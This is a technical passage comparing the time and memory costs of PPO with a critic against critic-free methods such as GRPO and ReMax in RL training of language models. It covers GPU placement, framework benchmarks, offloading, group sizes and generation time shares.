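As an example, we use four 7B models and 16 GPUs. We assume that when all 16 GPUs work on one call at a time, generation takes 40 seconds, the three scoring calls take 8 seconds each, and training takes 24 seconds each for the actor and the critic. These times are invented but close to those Mei and colleagues measured for such a setup. We also assume that a call takes exactly twice as long on half as many GPUs.

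With **colocated placement**, all four models share all 16 GPUs. Each GPU holds 7 GB of the critic's 112 GB training state. The models' calls run one after another, so the step takes 40 + 3 × 8 + 2 × 24 = 112 seconds. No GPU is ever idle, and the critic adds its full 32 seconds to the step.

With **separate placement**, each model has its own GPUs: eight for the actor, four for the critic, and two each for the reference and reward models. The critic's state takes 28 GB on each of its four GPUs and nothing on the others. Generation takes 80 seconds on the actor's GPUs while the other eight wait for responses. The three scoring calls then run at the same time and take 64 seconds, because the reference and reward models have only two GPUs each. The actor and critic then train at the same time, for 48 and 96 seconds respectively. The whole step takes 240 seconds, and the critic's GPUs are idle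 for 112 of them.

In **mixed placement**, the actor and reference model share eight GPUs, and the critic and reward model share the other eight. The critic's state takes 14 GB on each GPU in its half. Generation again takes 80 seconds, during which the critic's half is idle. Scoring takes 32 seconds because the critic and reward model run one after the other. The actor and critic then train in parallel for 48 seconds, which brings the total to 160 seconds.

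| Placement | Step | Idle share of all GPU time | Step without the critic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colocated | 112 s | 0% | 80 s | 29% |
| Separate | 240 s | 53% | 192 s, on 12 GPUs | 20% |
| Mixed | 160 s | 30% | 144 s | 10% |

The critic seems to add the least time to a step in the mixed placement, where it trains in parallel with the actor, which takes 48 seconds with or without it. But the critic still occupies GPUs that other models might use. Removing it leaves eight GPUs with only the reward model to run. If the remaining three models shared all 16 GPUs instead, the step would take 80 seconds, half the original time.

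Sheng and colleagues give an example of a similar split, in which the actor and critic train in parallel on separate GPUs and a third of their GPU time is spent idle while the other stages run.

### When separate GPUs are faster

The example strongly favors colocation because it assumes that doubling the GPUs halves the time. In practice, each GPU gets less text to process as the cluster grows, while the GPUs still have to exchange data. Sheng and colleagues kept the batch at 1,024 prompts and ran each model size on clusters ranging from the smallest that could hold the model to 128 GPUs. On average, multiplying the number of GPUs by a given factor multiplied throughput by only about two-thirds of that factor.

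The HybridFlow paper compares placements within one framework, which can run any of them. With four models of equal size, colocation was fastest on 16 to 64 A100 GPUs. On 96 GPUs with 13B models, and on 96 or 128 with 34B models, putting the actor and reference model on one half of the GPUs and the critic and reward model on the other was faster. Fully separate placement was fastest only for 13B models on 128 GPUs. The critic then had 32 GPUs and the actor 64, the same proportions as in the example above.

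A larger critic did not change this pattern much. With a 13B actor and a 70B critic, colocation beat the other placements by 44.8% on average on up to 64 GPUs. Giving the critic its own GPUs was better only on larger clusters.

REAL, a system by Mei and colleagues, can also move a model to different GPUs between calls. It searches for a fast plan, predicting how long each plan will take from short measurements of each model. For a 7B actor and 7B critic on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each, Mei and colleagues compared REAL's plan with a standard arrangement that runs every call on all 16 GPUs.

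| Call | All calls on 16 GPUs | REAL's plan | GPUs in REAL's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 44.2 s | 16.3 s | Both machines |
| Reward scoring | 7.3 s | 6.0 s | Machine 1 |
| Reference scoring | 7.6 s | 8.0 s | Machine 2, in parallel with reward scoring |
| Critic scoring | 6.8 s | 4.7 s | Both machines |
| Actor training | 24.7 s | 26.6 s | Machine 1 |
| Critic training | 24.3 s | 28.1 s | Machine 2, in parallel with actor training |
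| Whole step | 122.6 s | 64.0 s | |

Actor training took 26.6 seconds on eight GPUs and 24.7 on sixteen. The 16-GPU arrangement split each layer of the model across eight GPUs, which requires a lot of communication. Giving the second eight-GPU machine to the critic therefore slowed the actor by less than two seconds, and both models finished training in 28.1 seconds instead of 49.0.

Removing the critic from REAL's plan would probably shorten the step by between 10% and 30%, compared with 25% in the standard arrangement. If nothing else changed, the step would lose 4.7 seconds of critic scoring and 1.5 seconds of training, and would take 57.8 seconds, 10% less. If actor training could also use the second machine with no loss of efficiency, the step would take about 44.5 seconds, 30% less.

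Training the actor and critic in parallel helps less when they differ greatly in size, because the smaller model finishes early and its GPUs sit idle. REAL's plan for a 70B actor and a 7B critic on 128 GPUs was to train them one after the other. The critic's calls took 26.4 seconds of the 383.1-second step, or about 7%.

### What the 2024 benchmarks compared

Sheng and colleagues compared HybridFlow with three frameworks, each of which then had a fixed placement.

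| Framework | Placement | Actor and critic training | Actor weights for generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat | All models colocated | One after the other | Same GPUs, divided differently for each stage |
| OpenRLHF | Each model on its own GPUs | In parallel | A second copy on other GPUs |
| NeMo-Aligner | Actor with reference model, critic with reward model | In parallel | Same GPUs, same division for both stages |
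| HybridFlow | Any | Depends on the placement | Same GPUs, redivided without duplicate storage |

HybridFlow's experiments trained Llama models from 7B to 70B on up to 128 A100 GPUs, with prompts and responses of 1,024 tokens each. HybridFlow's throughput was 1.53 to 20.57 times that of the frameworks it was compared with. On PPO, it averaged 3.67 times the throughput of DeepSpeed-Chat, 3.25 times that of OpenRLHF and 12.52 times that of NeMo-Aligner.

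These results are now mainly of historical interest, and the largest ones have little to do with the critic. NeMo-Aligner's generation engine lacked a KV cache, so generation took up to 81.2% of its step time. HybridFlow also handled the actor's weights more efficiently, which made switching the actor from training to generation up to 78.2 seconds faster with 70B models.

The stage timings in Hu and colleagues' 2024 paper support the same point more directly. The researchers ran PPO on 1,024 prompts with Llama 2 7B models and 16 A800 GPUs, using OpenRLHF and a version of DeepSpeed-Chat that they had tuned themselves.

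| Stage | OpenRLHF, separate placement | DeepSpeed-Chat, colocated |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 263 s | 590 s |
| Updating the generation weights | 4 s | 66 s |
| Scoring | 33 s | 74 s |
| Training | 171 s | 126 s |
| Whole step | 471 s | 855 s |

OpenRLHF was 1.82 times as fast overall, but its training stage, which includes most of the critic's work, was 45 seconds slower. The same was true with 13B models. The overall gain came mostly from vLLM's faster generation, and OpenRLHF handled the critic worse, at least at these sizes.

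The critic used four of the 16 GPUs in the OpenRLHF run. These four were idle during generation and the weight update, and therefore for at least 57% of the step. Removing the critic would free a quarter of the GPUs but might not shorten the step, because the actor would still need to train. If the four GPUs joined the four that ran vLLM and generation became twice as fast, the step would take about 340 seconds, or 28% less. This is the best case, because doubling the number of GPUs rarely doubles generation speed.

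### PPO against ReMax in one framework

ReMax replaces the critic with one extra greedy response per prompt, so running it and PPO in the same framework comes close to directly comparing the cost of a critic with that of an extra response. Sheng and colleagues ran both in HybridFlow, but they show absolute throughputs only in charts and give speedups over other frameworks in the text. For 7B models on 128 GPUs, HybridFlow was 1.68 times as fast as OpenRLHF on PPO and 1.53 times as fast on ReMax.

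The ratio of the two speedups, 1.68 to 1.53, is 1.10, so switching from PPO to ReMax changed OpenRLHF's throughput by a factor 10% larger than HybridFlow's. Neither factor can be calculated from the speedups alone. Throughput here means all prompt and response tokens in a batch divided by the step time, but it is unclear from this definition whether ReMax's greedy responses count. If they do, ReMax's throughput includes text that it never trains on.

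Mei and colleagues' timings for the standard arrangement give a rough estimate of the time ReMax would save. Removing the critic saves 31.1 of the 122.6 seconds, but ReMax must generate a second set of 512 responses and score them with the reward model, which adds 7.3 seconds.

- If the second set takes as long to generate as the first, the ReMax step takes 143.0 seconds, 17% longer than PPO.
- If generating the second set alongside the first took no extra time, the step would take 98.8 seconds, 19% less than PPO.

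No real system reaches the limit in the second case, but decoding both sets together still saves time because each read of the actor's weights then produces tokens for twice as many responses. ReMax is faster than PPO here if the second set adds less than 23.8 seconds to generation, or 54% of the time the first set takes. ReMax can therefore be faster or slower than PPO depending on how the framework schedules generation.

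Mei and colleagues also tested ReMax and GRPO, with a 70B actor on 128 GPUs, but they compared REAL only with the standard arrangement for each algorithm, not with PPO. Across ReMax, GRPO and DPO (which trains directly on ranked pairs of responses), REAL raised throughput by 87% on average. ReMax gained the most because its two generation calls ran at the same time under REAL. GRPO gained less because its groups made the batch eight times as large, which already kept the GPUs busy with arithmetic and left less waste to remove.

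### Moving the critic to CPU memory

The critic runs for only part of each step, so its training state does not have to stay in GPU memory. Offloading moves some or all of that state to CPU memory, which is much larger. This frees GPU memory, but copying the data back before the GPUs can use it takes time.

Some frameworks move a model's state to CPU memory between calls, often calling this "sleep mode". The 4B critic that Li and colleagues trained on eight GPUs has a full training state of 64 GB, or 8 GB per GPU. At 25 GB per second, roughly what a PCIe 4.0 connection between a GPU and its CPU can sustain, each GPU needs 0.32 seconds to move its share out and the same to bring it back. Two round trips per step, one for scoring and one for training, would take 1.3 seconds, about 0.2% of the 582-second step. If the actor's state also moves out while the critic trains, the two never need GPU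 memory at the same time, and the peak for model states falls from 16 GB to 8 GB per GPU, the same as without a critic.

Offloading therefore weakens the memory argument for critic-free methods in the case where it was strongest. Without offloading, four 7B models do not fit on two 80 GB GPUs. If idle models are kept in CPU memory, the largest requirement is 56 GB per GPU, for the model being trained. Moving that model between CPU and GPU memory takes 2.2 seconds each way. The machine would need up to about 250 GB of free CPU memory, and the activations would have to fit in the remaining 24 GB per GPU.

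Adam offloading instead keeps the 32-bit master weights and the two moments in CPU memory permanently, and the CPU carries out the optimizer's update. This removes 12 of the critic's 16 bytes per parameter from the GPUs. However, the GPUs must send the gradients to the CPU and receive new weights after every mini-batch. For a 7B critic on four GPUs, these transfers take about 0.28 seconds per update at the same speed, and the CPU is also much slower than a GPU at the arithmetic. The transfers add about 2 seconds to a step with eight updates, and would add about 22 seconds with the 80 updates per step that *Knowing When to Ask* used.

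Adam offloading can determine whether PPO runs at all for large models on few GPUs. In their largest test, Hu and colleagues ran a 70B critic on four GPUs. Its full training state would take 280 GB per GPU, but offloading, which they used for every model, reduces this to at most 70 GB. They also list PPO with 7B models on four RTX 4090 cards as a supported setup. These cards have 96 GB of memory in total, less than the 112 GB that a single 7B critic needs without offloading.

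Sheng and colleagues disabled optimizer offloading in their benchmark to keep the comparison fair, although HybridFlow moves the actor's generation weights to CPU memory during training. Their throughput figures therefore exclude the time added by optimizer offloading, which users with fewer GPUs may need.

### OpenRLHF and verl since 2024

OpenRLHF stood out in 2024 for placing models on separate GPUs, but it no longer recommends this as the usual setup. In its current documentation, *Architecture Foundation* recommends colocating all models and vLLM on the same GPUs for most workloads, with sleep mode to free memory between phases. The *Hybrid Engine* guide recommends separate GPU groups mainly for models of 70B and above, or for runs that still exhaust GPU memory.

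The guide also suggests how much GPU memory to give vLLM, and for PPO this seems to work only with offloading. For 8B models on eight 80 GB A100s, it suggests 60%, which leaves 32 GB per GPU. By the 16-byte count, an actor, critic, reference model and reward model of this size take 36 GB per GPU, so part of their state must be offloaded while vLLM runs. Without the critic, the other three models take 20 GB and fit without offloading. vLLM's sleep mode is unavailable in asynchronous training because generation never pauses.

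As of September 2026, OpenRLHF still uses PPO with a full critic by default. The example command on its project page places all four models on the same eight GPUs and turns on sleep mode for vLLM and DeepSpeed. Users can switch to GRPO, RLOO or another critic-free method by changing one setting. The newest option, FlashREINFORCE, generates one response per prompt and uses the mean reward of the whole batch as its baseline.

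Switching algorithms is just as simple in verl. The commands in *SPPO* (2026) run ReMax through verl's PPO program and select the algorithm with a single setting. They give the inference engine 80% of GPU memory for both the 1.5B and 7B actors. Like HybridFlow, verl supports both colocated and split placement.

The most direct published comparison of the two frameworks is by OpenRLHF's developers. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRLHF*, timed OpenRLHF 0.8.5 and verl 0.4.0 on eight H200 GPUs. At each of four limits on response length, they used DAPO, a critic-free variant of GRPO, to train Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows verl's time per step divided by OpenRLHF's.

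| Model | 1K tokens | 2K tokens | 4K tokens | 8K tokens | Geometric mean | Average given in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| 7B | 1.08 | 1.56 | 1.12 | 1.03 | 1.18 | 1.42 |
| 14B | 1.12 | 1.46 | 1.49 | 1.56 | 1.39 | 1.68 |

The paper defines its average as the geometric mean of these ratios, but the published timings give lower averages for all three models. OpenRLHF was faster in every case, though only by 3% for the 7B model at 8K tokens. Sheng and colleagues had found HybridFlow faster than OpenRLHF a year earlier. Each team found its own framework faster, and the two tests used different versions, algorithms and hardware, so neither result is good evidence about which framework is faster today.

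Hu and colleagues also report that OpenRLHF finished PPO on 1,024 prompts in 236.8 seconds, compared with 855.09 seconds for DeepSpeed-Chat. The DeepSpeed-Chat figure is identical to the 2024 result, so it is probably the old measurement. OpenRLHF took 471.11 seconds in 2024. If the hardware was the same, changes to the framework and its settings roughly halved PPO's training time without removing the critic.

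### Framework or critic?

In the colocated timings for actors and critics of equal size, removing the critic would make a step 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. Most speed gaps between frameworks in 2024 were larger, while the 2025 gap between OpenRLHF and verl was similar, at 1.15 to 1.39 times by the corrected averages. The choice of framework therefore mattered more than dropping the critic when the alternatives had slow generation engines, and matters about as much between the more mature 2025 versions of OpenRLHF and verl.

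These speedups don't isolate the critic's effect, because both frameworks in each comparison ran the same algorithm, either PPO with a critic or DAPO without one. The results reflect differences in generation engines, weight transfers, model placement and how well each team tuned the other's software. Measuring the critic's effect requires running PPO and a critic-free method in the same version of one framework, with the placement chosen separately for each. Reusing PPO's placement for the critic-free method would leave the critic's GPUs idle and understate the savings from removing it.

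Mei and colleagues' 7B timings come closest to a direct comparison between changing the framework and removing the critic. Switching from the standard arrangement to REAL's plan while keeping the critic saved 58.6 seconds per step, nearly twice what removing the critic would save. A team with a slow framework would gain more from fixing the framework first, and could still drop the critic afterwards to save a further 10% to 30%.

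## What does a larger group of samples cost?

Dropping the critic saves 10% to 30% of a step's time only if the actor generates no more responses than before. A larger group often adds responses, and each one takes time to generate, score and train on. Generating another response adds little time while the GPU has room to run more at once. Once the GPU is full, generating twice as many responses takes about twice as long.

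### Fixed prompts or a fixed batch

A larger group means more responses per step if the number of prompts stays fixed, or fewer prompts if the batch size stays fixed. The table shows both cases for a GRPO step that starts with 128 prompts and eight responses per prompt, for a total of 1,024 responses.

| Group size | Responses for 128 prompts | Prompts covered by 1,024 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 1,024 |
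| 8 | 1,024 | 128 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 64 |
| 64 | 8,192 | 16 |

At a fixed batch, GRPO pays for its baseline by covering fewer prompts than PPO, with little or no extra GPU time.

Using larger groups on fewer prompts may do little harm. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30B model on mathematics with 128 prompts and groups of 8, and with 64 prompts and groups of 16. Accuracy rose at about the same rate per response in both runs, and also in a second pair of runs with 2,048 responses per update. They tried only these two group sizes, and they chose prompts that the actor solved about half the time. They also counted only the responses kept for training, so the number generated may have differed between runs.

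*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7B model with LoRA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for 300 steps on one H100 GPU. It kept the prompts fixed and changed only the group size, which makes the cost of a larger group much easier to see.

| Group size | GPU-hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 48.2% |
| 4 | 2.4 | 51.0% |
| 8 | 3.6 | 52.8% |
| 16 | 6.2 | 54.2% |
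| 32 | 11.7 | 54.8% |
| 64 | 22.8 | 55.1% |
| 128 | 44.5 | 55.3% |

Going from 2 to 16 responses per prompt multiplied training time by 3.4, and going from 16 to 128 multiplied it by 7.2, though both are eightfold increases in responses. Training time in every row is within 5% of a fixed 1.1 hours plus 0.33 hours for each response in the group. The fixed time is a large share of the total for small groups, so enlarging them increases training time less than proportionally. The accuracy figures have standard errors of 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points, so the runs give no evidence that groups above 16 helped.

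*Search-E1* (2026), which trains a 3B model to answer questions with a search tool, also found little gain from larger groups. Raising the group size from 5 to 8 produced 60% more responses and took 46% more time, but added only 0.1 points of accuracy. Cutting it to 3 lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), models learned the most from a given number of prompts with groups of 32, but smaller groups worked better when compute was limited.

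A larger batch makes each step slower but can shorten the whole run, because the run may need fewer steps. Li and colleagues at Tencent kept the group size at 8 and raised the number of prompts from 128 to 1,024, making the batch eight times larger. The run still needed 122,880 responses to reach its accuracy target, but it took 15 updates instead of 120 and finished in 8.4 hours instead of 11.9. This required raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. When they doubled the batch without changing the learning rate, the run needed 67% more responses and took 16.9 hours. The benefit also had a limit, since a run with 2,048 prompts needed 60% more responses than one with 1,024.

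Fayyazi and colleagues used the same number of steps and the same learning rate for every group size, so their table could not show such a saving.

### What one more response costs to decode

At each decoding step, the GPU reads the model's weights once for all the responses it is generating. An 8B model has 16 GB of 16-bit weights, and an H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second, so each step takes at least 4.8 milliseconds, whether the GPU is generating one response or a hundred.

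Each additional response adds some work, mainly reading its KV cache. For the 8B model below, a 2,048-token response has a 0.27 GB cache, which takes 0.08 milliseconds to read. The second response therefore adds about a sixtieth of the time the first one took. The following estimates assume that the responses in progress average 2,048 tokens and that memory speed is the only limit.

| Responses in progress | Time per pass | Time per token |
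|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 ms | 4.9 ms |
| 16 | 6.1 ms | 0.38 ms |
| 64 | 9.9 ms | 0.15 ms |
| 128 | 15.0 ms | 0.12 ms |

A pass with 16 responses takes only 25% longer than a pass with one. A pass with 128 takes 52% longer than a pass with 64, because by then the GPU spends more time reading caches than weights. Arithmetic would become the limit at about 300 responses on this GPU, but at these lengths the caches would fill its memory first. Further responses would then have to wait until others finish, so generation time would grow in proportion to the number of responses.

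In measurements at Tencent, extra responses added proportionally less time in PPO runs than in GRPO runs with another model. In the PPO runs, Li and colleagues collected 256 responses in 39 seconds and 1,024 in 68 seconds, so each additional 256 took about 10 seconds on average, a quarter of the time for the first 256. In the GRPO runs, doubling the batch from 1,024 responses made collection take 1.53 times as long, and quadrupling it made collection take 2.93 times as long. These systems generate and train at the same time, so the figures are times between updates, not pure decoding times.

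Doubling the number of responses per problem can nearly double the time required. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) timed a 4B model on 30 competition problems with one B200 GPU. Sixteen responses per problem took 477 seconds and thirty-two took 931, or 1.95 times as long. This would be expected if sixteen per problem had already filled the GPU, although the timings aren't enough to establish what the limit was.

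Fayyazi and colleagues also found that generation time grew almost exactly in proportion to group size, from 2.55 hours with groups of 10 to 8.10 hours with groups of 32, while the time for forward and backward passes rose only from 1.65 to 3.60 hours. This is the opposite of the usual pattern. Their code may have generated the responses in small chunks, which would make the GPU read the weights again for each chunk. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) found that sampling takes up much more of the training time when it is done in small batches, and recommends generating many responses at once and then training on them in smaller batches.

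### KV cache and critic memory

In the KV cache of an 8B model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, the keys and values of one token take

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes} = 128 \text{ KiB}$$

A response of 4,096 tokens takes 0.5 GiB of GPU memory, so a group of sixteen takes 8 GiB (8.6 GB). The training state of an 8B critic takes 128 GB, about fifteen times as much.

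The engine generates many groups at once. If all 1,024 responses in a batch were in memory at full length, their caches would take 550 GB, more than four times the critic's training state. PPO needs the same amount for the same number of responses, so GRPO needs more cache memory than PPO only when its groups enlarge the batch. Even then, the engine can avoid using more memory by making some responses wait, which makes generation take longer.

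The memory that a critic frees can hold more responses if three conditions are met:

- the critic's training state would otherwise stay in GPU memory during generation;
- the critic shares its GPUs with the inference engine;
- the engine has responses waiting for cache space.

Suppose four 8B models share eight 80 GB GPUs without offloading. Their states take 36 GB per GPU. The generation engine needs another 16 GB for its copy of the actor's weights and perhaps 4 GB of working space, which leaves 24 GB for the cache, enough for 44 full-length responses. Removing the critic increases the space for the cache to 40 GB, enough for 74 responses. By the earlier estimate of reading times, this 68% increase in responses would make generation only about 30% faster, because the GPU must also read the additional caches.

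If sleep mode already moves the critic to CPU memory during generation, removing the critic frees no room for the cache. If the critic has its own GPUs, those GPUs help only after the framework reassigns them to generation. Each new copy of the engine also needs its own copy of the weights.

Groups also save some memory because all their responses start from the same prompt, so the engine can compute and store the prompt's keys and values once for the whole group. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, sixteen separate copies would take 2 GiB, while a shared copy takes 128 MiB. At a fixed batch of 1,024 responses, groups of 16 also reduce the number of prompts to process from 1,024 to 64. Processing a prompt is fast compared with decoding, so the time saved matters mainly when prompts are long.

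In *BroRL* (2025), generating 512 responses per prompt instead of 16 raised throughput from 36.5 to 72.4 responses per second. *BroRL* attributes this to both better use of the GPU's arithmetic capacity and more reuse of prompt caches, so these numbers don't show how much of the gain came from cache reuse.

### Scoring, training and the longest response

The system must also score and train on every added response. Both steps already process many tokens in parallel, so their time grows roughly in proportion to the number of responses. When Li and colleagues at Tencent doubled the GRPO batch, the actor's update went from 101 to 209 seconds.

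In *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026), a GRPO step with an 8B model and groups of 8 on eight H100 GPUs took 7.8 seconds to generate responses, 1.1 to score them and 2.3 to update the actor. Doubling the group size would add 3.4 seconds of scoring and updating, or 30% of the step, even if the extra responses took no time to generate. If generation time doubled too, the step would take twice as long.

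The 5,120-token PPO profile from *Unlocking the Critic* allows a similar comparison for a system with a critic. After generation, the actor took 203 seconds to process and train on 1,024 responses, and the critic took 189. Another 1,024 responses would therefore have added more time than the critic did, even if generating them took no time.

Training also runs out of memory sooner than generation because it must store activations and gradients. In *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025), updates ran out of memory above 32 responses per GPU. The usual remedy is gradient accumulation, in which the GPU processes the batch in several parts and adds up the gradients. This limits memory use, but each part adds to the training time.

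In synchronous training, the actor can't start its update until the longest response is finished. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that 80% of a batch of 512 responses ended within 3,000 tokens, while about 5% could run to the length limit. The GPU still reads all the weights at every pass, even as fewer responses remain. With ordinary scheduling, the paper measured an idle share of 74% during generation.

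A larger group lengthens this wait mainly when the batch is small. If 5% of responses reach the limit, the chance that at least one does is 19% in a batch of 4, 81% in a batch of 32, and over 99% in a batch of 128. In a batch of 1,024, some response almost always reaches the limit already, so doubling the group size hardly changes the length of the longest one.

### Groups with identical rewards

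A group whose responses all get the same reward costs as much to generate as any other but gives GRPO no reward gradient. If each response is correct with probability p, a group of G has identical rewards with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 72% | 53% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 19% | 4% |
| 20% or 80% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
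| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The waste therefore comes mostly from prompts that are very easy or very hard for the actor, and real training sets contain many of these. In *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026) used a 3B Llama model to sample answers to the MATH training problems. More than 28% of the problems needed at least eight attempts before one was correct.

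Two papers found that a large share of groups were wasted because every sample in the group received the same reward. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4B model on mathematics with groups of 8 and found identical rewards in 430 of 902 groups, or 48%. *Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) sampled 100 groups of 8 in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks. All eight attempts failed in 25 groups, and all eight succeeded in 14. The share of groups with identical rewards stayed near 40% during training. Generation took about 95% of the training time, so most of the time spent on these groups had already passed when their rewards were known.

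Discarding groups whose responses all have zero advantage after generation saves training time but not generation time. Keeping them also weakens the gradient, which Zhai and Wang describe as dilution. The loss averages over all responses in the batch, so if 40% have zero advantage, the gradient is 60% as large as it would be if they were discarded.

Larger groups waste fewer responses even when the batch size is fixed. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), which trains models that control robots, kept each update at 512 attempts and raised the group size from 8 to 16 and 32. Groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed became rarer, and a method for recovering a signal from them went from clearly useful to almost useless. In *BroRL*, 62% of responses were usable with groups of 512, compared with 41% with groups of 16.

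These percentages make larger groups look better than they are. In a batch of 1,024 responses to prompts that the actor solves 5% of the time, about 51 responses are correct on average, whatever the group size. With groups of 8, about 43 prompts have mixed rewards, and their groups contain 345 responses. With groups of 32, only 26 prompts have mixed rewards, but their groups contain 826 responses. The number of usable responses more than doubles, but all the additional ones are wrong answers that now share a group with a correct one.

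A critic avoids this problem because its baseline doesn't come from the group. If the critic predicts 0.1 for a hard prompt and the response is wrong, the advantage is −0.1, so the response still contributes to the update.

### Four responses or thirty-two

Chen and colleagues measured the savings from replacing groups of eight responses with single responses. Their method, HP-RLVR, has no critic either and uses the average reward of all earlier responses as its baseline. The model predicts each token of the finished response twice, once normally and once with the rest of the response and the verifier's result added to the context. Tokens whose predictions change more get more of the credit or blame.

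Qwen3-8B was trained with LoRA for 100 steps on eight Ascend 910B processors. Each step used four prompts. HP-RLVR generated one response per prompt, for a total of 4 per step, while GRPO generated eight per prompt, for a total of 32.

| Task | GRPO time | HP-RLVR time | GRPO time ÷ HP-RLVR time | GRPO score | HP-RLVR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 168 min | 138 min | 1.21 | 63.1% | 65.7% |
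| Code | 99 min | 68 min | 1.46 | 40.7% | 38.9% |
| ALFWorld | 3,390 min | 1,471 min | 2.30 | 65.3% | 62.5% |

GRPO generated eight times as many responses but took only 1.21 to 2.30 times as long, probably in part because four responses leave most of a processor's capacity unused during decoding. The length limit may also matter. Training on mathematics cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, and 42% of responses reached that limit in a GRPO run with the 4B model. At that rate, at least one of four responses reaches the limit 88% of the time, so a step with four responses usually needs as many decoding passes as a step with 32.

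The ratios understate how much time the 28 additional responses add, because HP-RLVR spends time on scoring that GRPO doesn't need. With a 1.7B model on mathematics, HP-RLVR was slower, taking 140 minutes compared with 93 for GRPO. It also took about as long with the 1.7B model as with the 8B one, which suggests that much of its time went to work that doesn't depend on model size.

The timings also don't measure how long each method takes to reach the same accuracy, because both ran for 100 steps. Each score is the best of four checkpoints from a single training run. GRPO scored higher on code and ALFWorld and lower on mathematics, but longer or repeated runs could change these rankings.

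The batches were also very small. In a run with 512 prompts, sampling eight responses per prompt instead of one would raise the batch from 512 to 4,096 responses. The GPUs would have far less spare capacity for the extra responses, so the ratio would probably be much closer to eight.

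## When does generation, not training, take most of the time?

In the runs compared below, generation takes 23% to 95% of the time. It tends to take most of the time when a few responses are much longer than the rest, when an agent takes many turns, or when the inference engine decodes slowly. Scoring and training can take longer than generation when responses are short, when the system trains on each response several times, or when it trains a critic.

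The share of time spent on generation affects the choice between a critic and extra samples, because each extra response adds work both during and outside generation, while a critic adds work only outside it.

### Measured shares

Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, timed two stages of training for models that reason in Cantonese. Chen and colleagues profiled one of the GRPO runs they compared with HP-RLVR. The other figures come from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism*; Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHFSpec*; Zhang and colleagues; and Zhai and Wang. These four teams wanted to speed up generation, so they had reason to look at settings where it is slow.

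| Run | Length limit | Hardware | Algorithm | Time counted | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, 30B sparse model, first stage | 4,096 tokens | 8 H100 | GRPO with LoRA | Whole step | 23% |
| Cheng and colleagues, 8B, first stage | 4,096 tokens | 4 H100 | GRPO | Whole step | 37% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 8B | Several, up to 16K tokens | 8 A40 | Synchronous RLHF | Generation, scoring, training | 64–82% |
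| Wang and colleagues | – | – | RLHF with four models | Generation, scoring, training | Over 68.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 16K tokens | – | – | Generation, scoring, training | Up to 70% |
| Chen and colleagues, 4B | 1,024 tokens | 8 Ascend 910B | GRPO with LoRA | Whole run | 72.9% |
| Cheng and colleagues, 8B, second stage | 16,384 tokens | 8 H100 | GRPO | Whole step | 80.8% |
| Cheng and colleagues, 30B sparse model, second stage | 16,384 tokens | 16 H100 | GRPO with LoRA | Whole step | 86.6% |
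| Zhai and Wang, 7B agent in ALFWorld | 30 turns | 2 RTX 6000 Ada | GRPO with LoRA | Whole run | About 95% |

The two rows with dashes are less precise than the others. Wang and colleagues give 68.4% as a minimum for a system with an actor, critic, reference model and reward model, but they don't name a model size or GPU for that figure. Zhang and colleagues give 70% for a limit of 16K tokens, but the timing chart they cite is for an 8B model with a limit of 4K.

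The HybridFlow paper's figure of 58.9% does not belong in this table because it covers the actor's generation and training together, so generation alone must take less. In Mei and colleagues' standard arrangement of four 7B models, the actor's generation and training together take 56% of the step, and generation alone takes only 36%.

### Short and long reasoning in one project

Cheng and colleagues trained the same two models in both stages, so their runs show how much the task can change generation's share of the time. The models are an ordinary 8B model and a 30B mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token.

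The first stage taught the models to reason in Cantonese on translated school arithmetic problems. Each step used 8 prompts with 16 responses per prompt, and the reward favoured reasoning between 100 and 1,300 characters long, so the responses were short. The second stage used 192 responses per step from six kinds of task, including competition-style programming, mathematics and office work with tools. It also raised the length limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens and doubled the number of GPUs.

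| Time per step | 8B, first stage | 8B, second stage | 30B, first stage | 30B, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 24 s | 373 s | 23 s | 770 s |
| Everything else | 41 s | 89 s | 74 s | 119 s |
| Whole step | 65 s | 462 s | 96 s | 889 s |

Generation took 16 times as long in the second stage as in the first for the 8B model, and 34 times as long for the 30B model. Everything else took only about twice as long for the 8B model and 61% longer for the 30B model. The first-stage times are averages over 150 steps, and the second-stage times are medians.

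In the first stage, generation finished so quickly that smaller tasks took up a large part of each step. For the 8B model, training took 22% of the time and computing log-probabilities took 16%. Waking the inference engine and sending it new weights took another 15%, or about 10 seconds per step. For the 30B model, training took 41% and log-probabilities took 28%, each more than generation.

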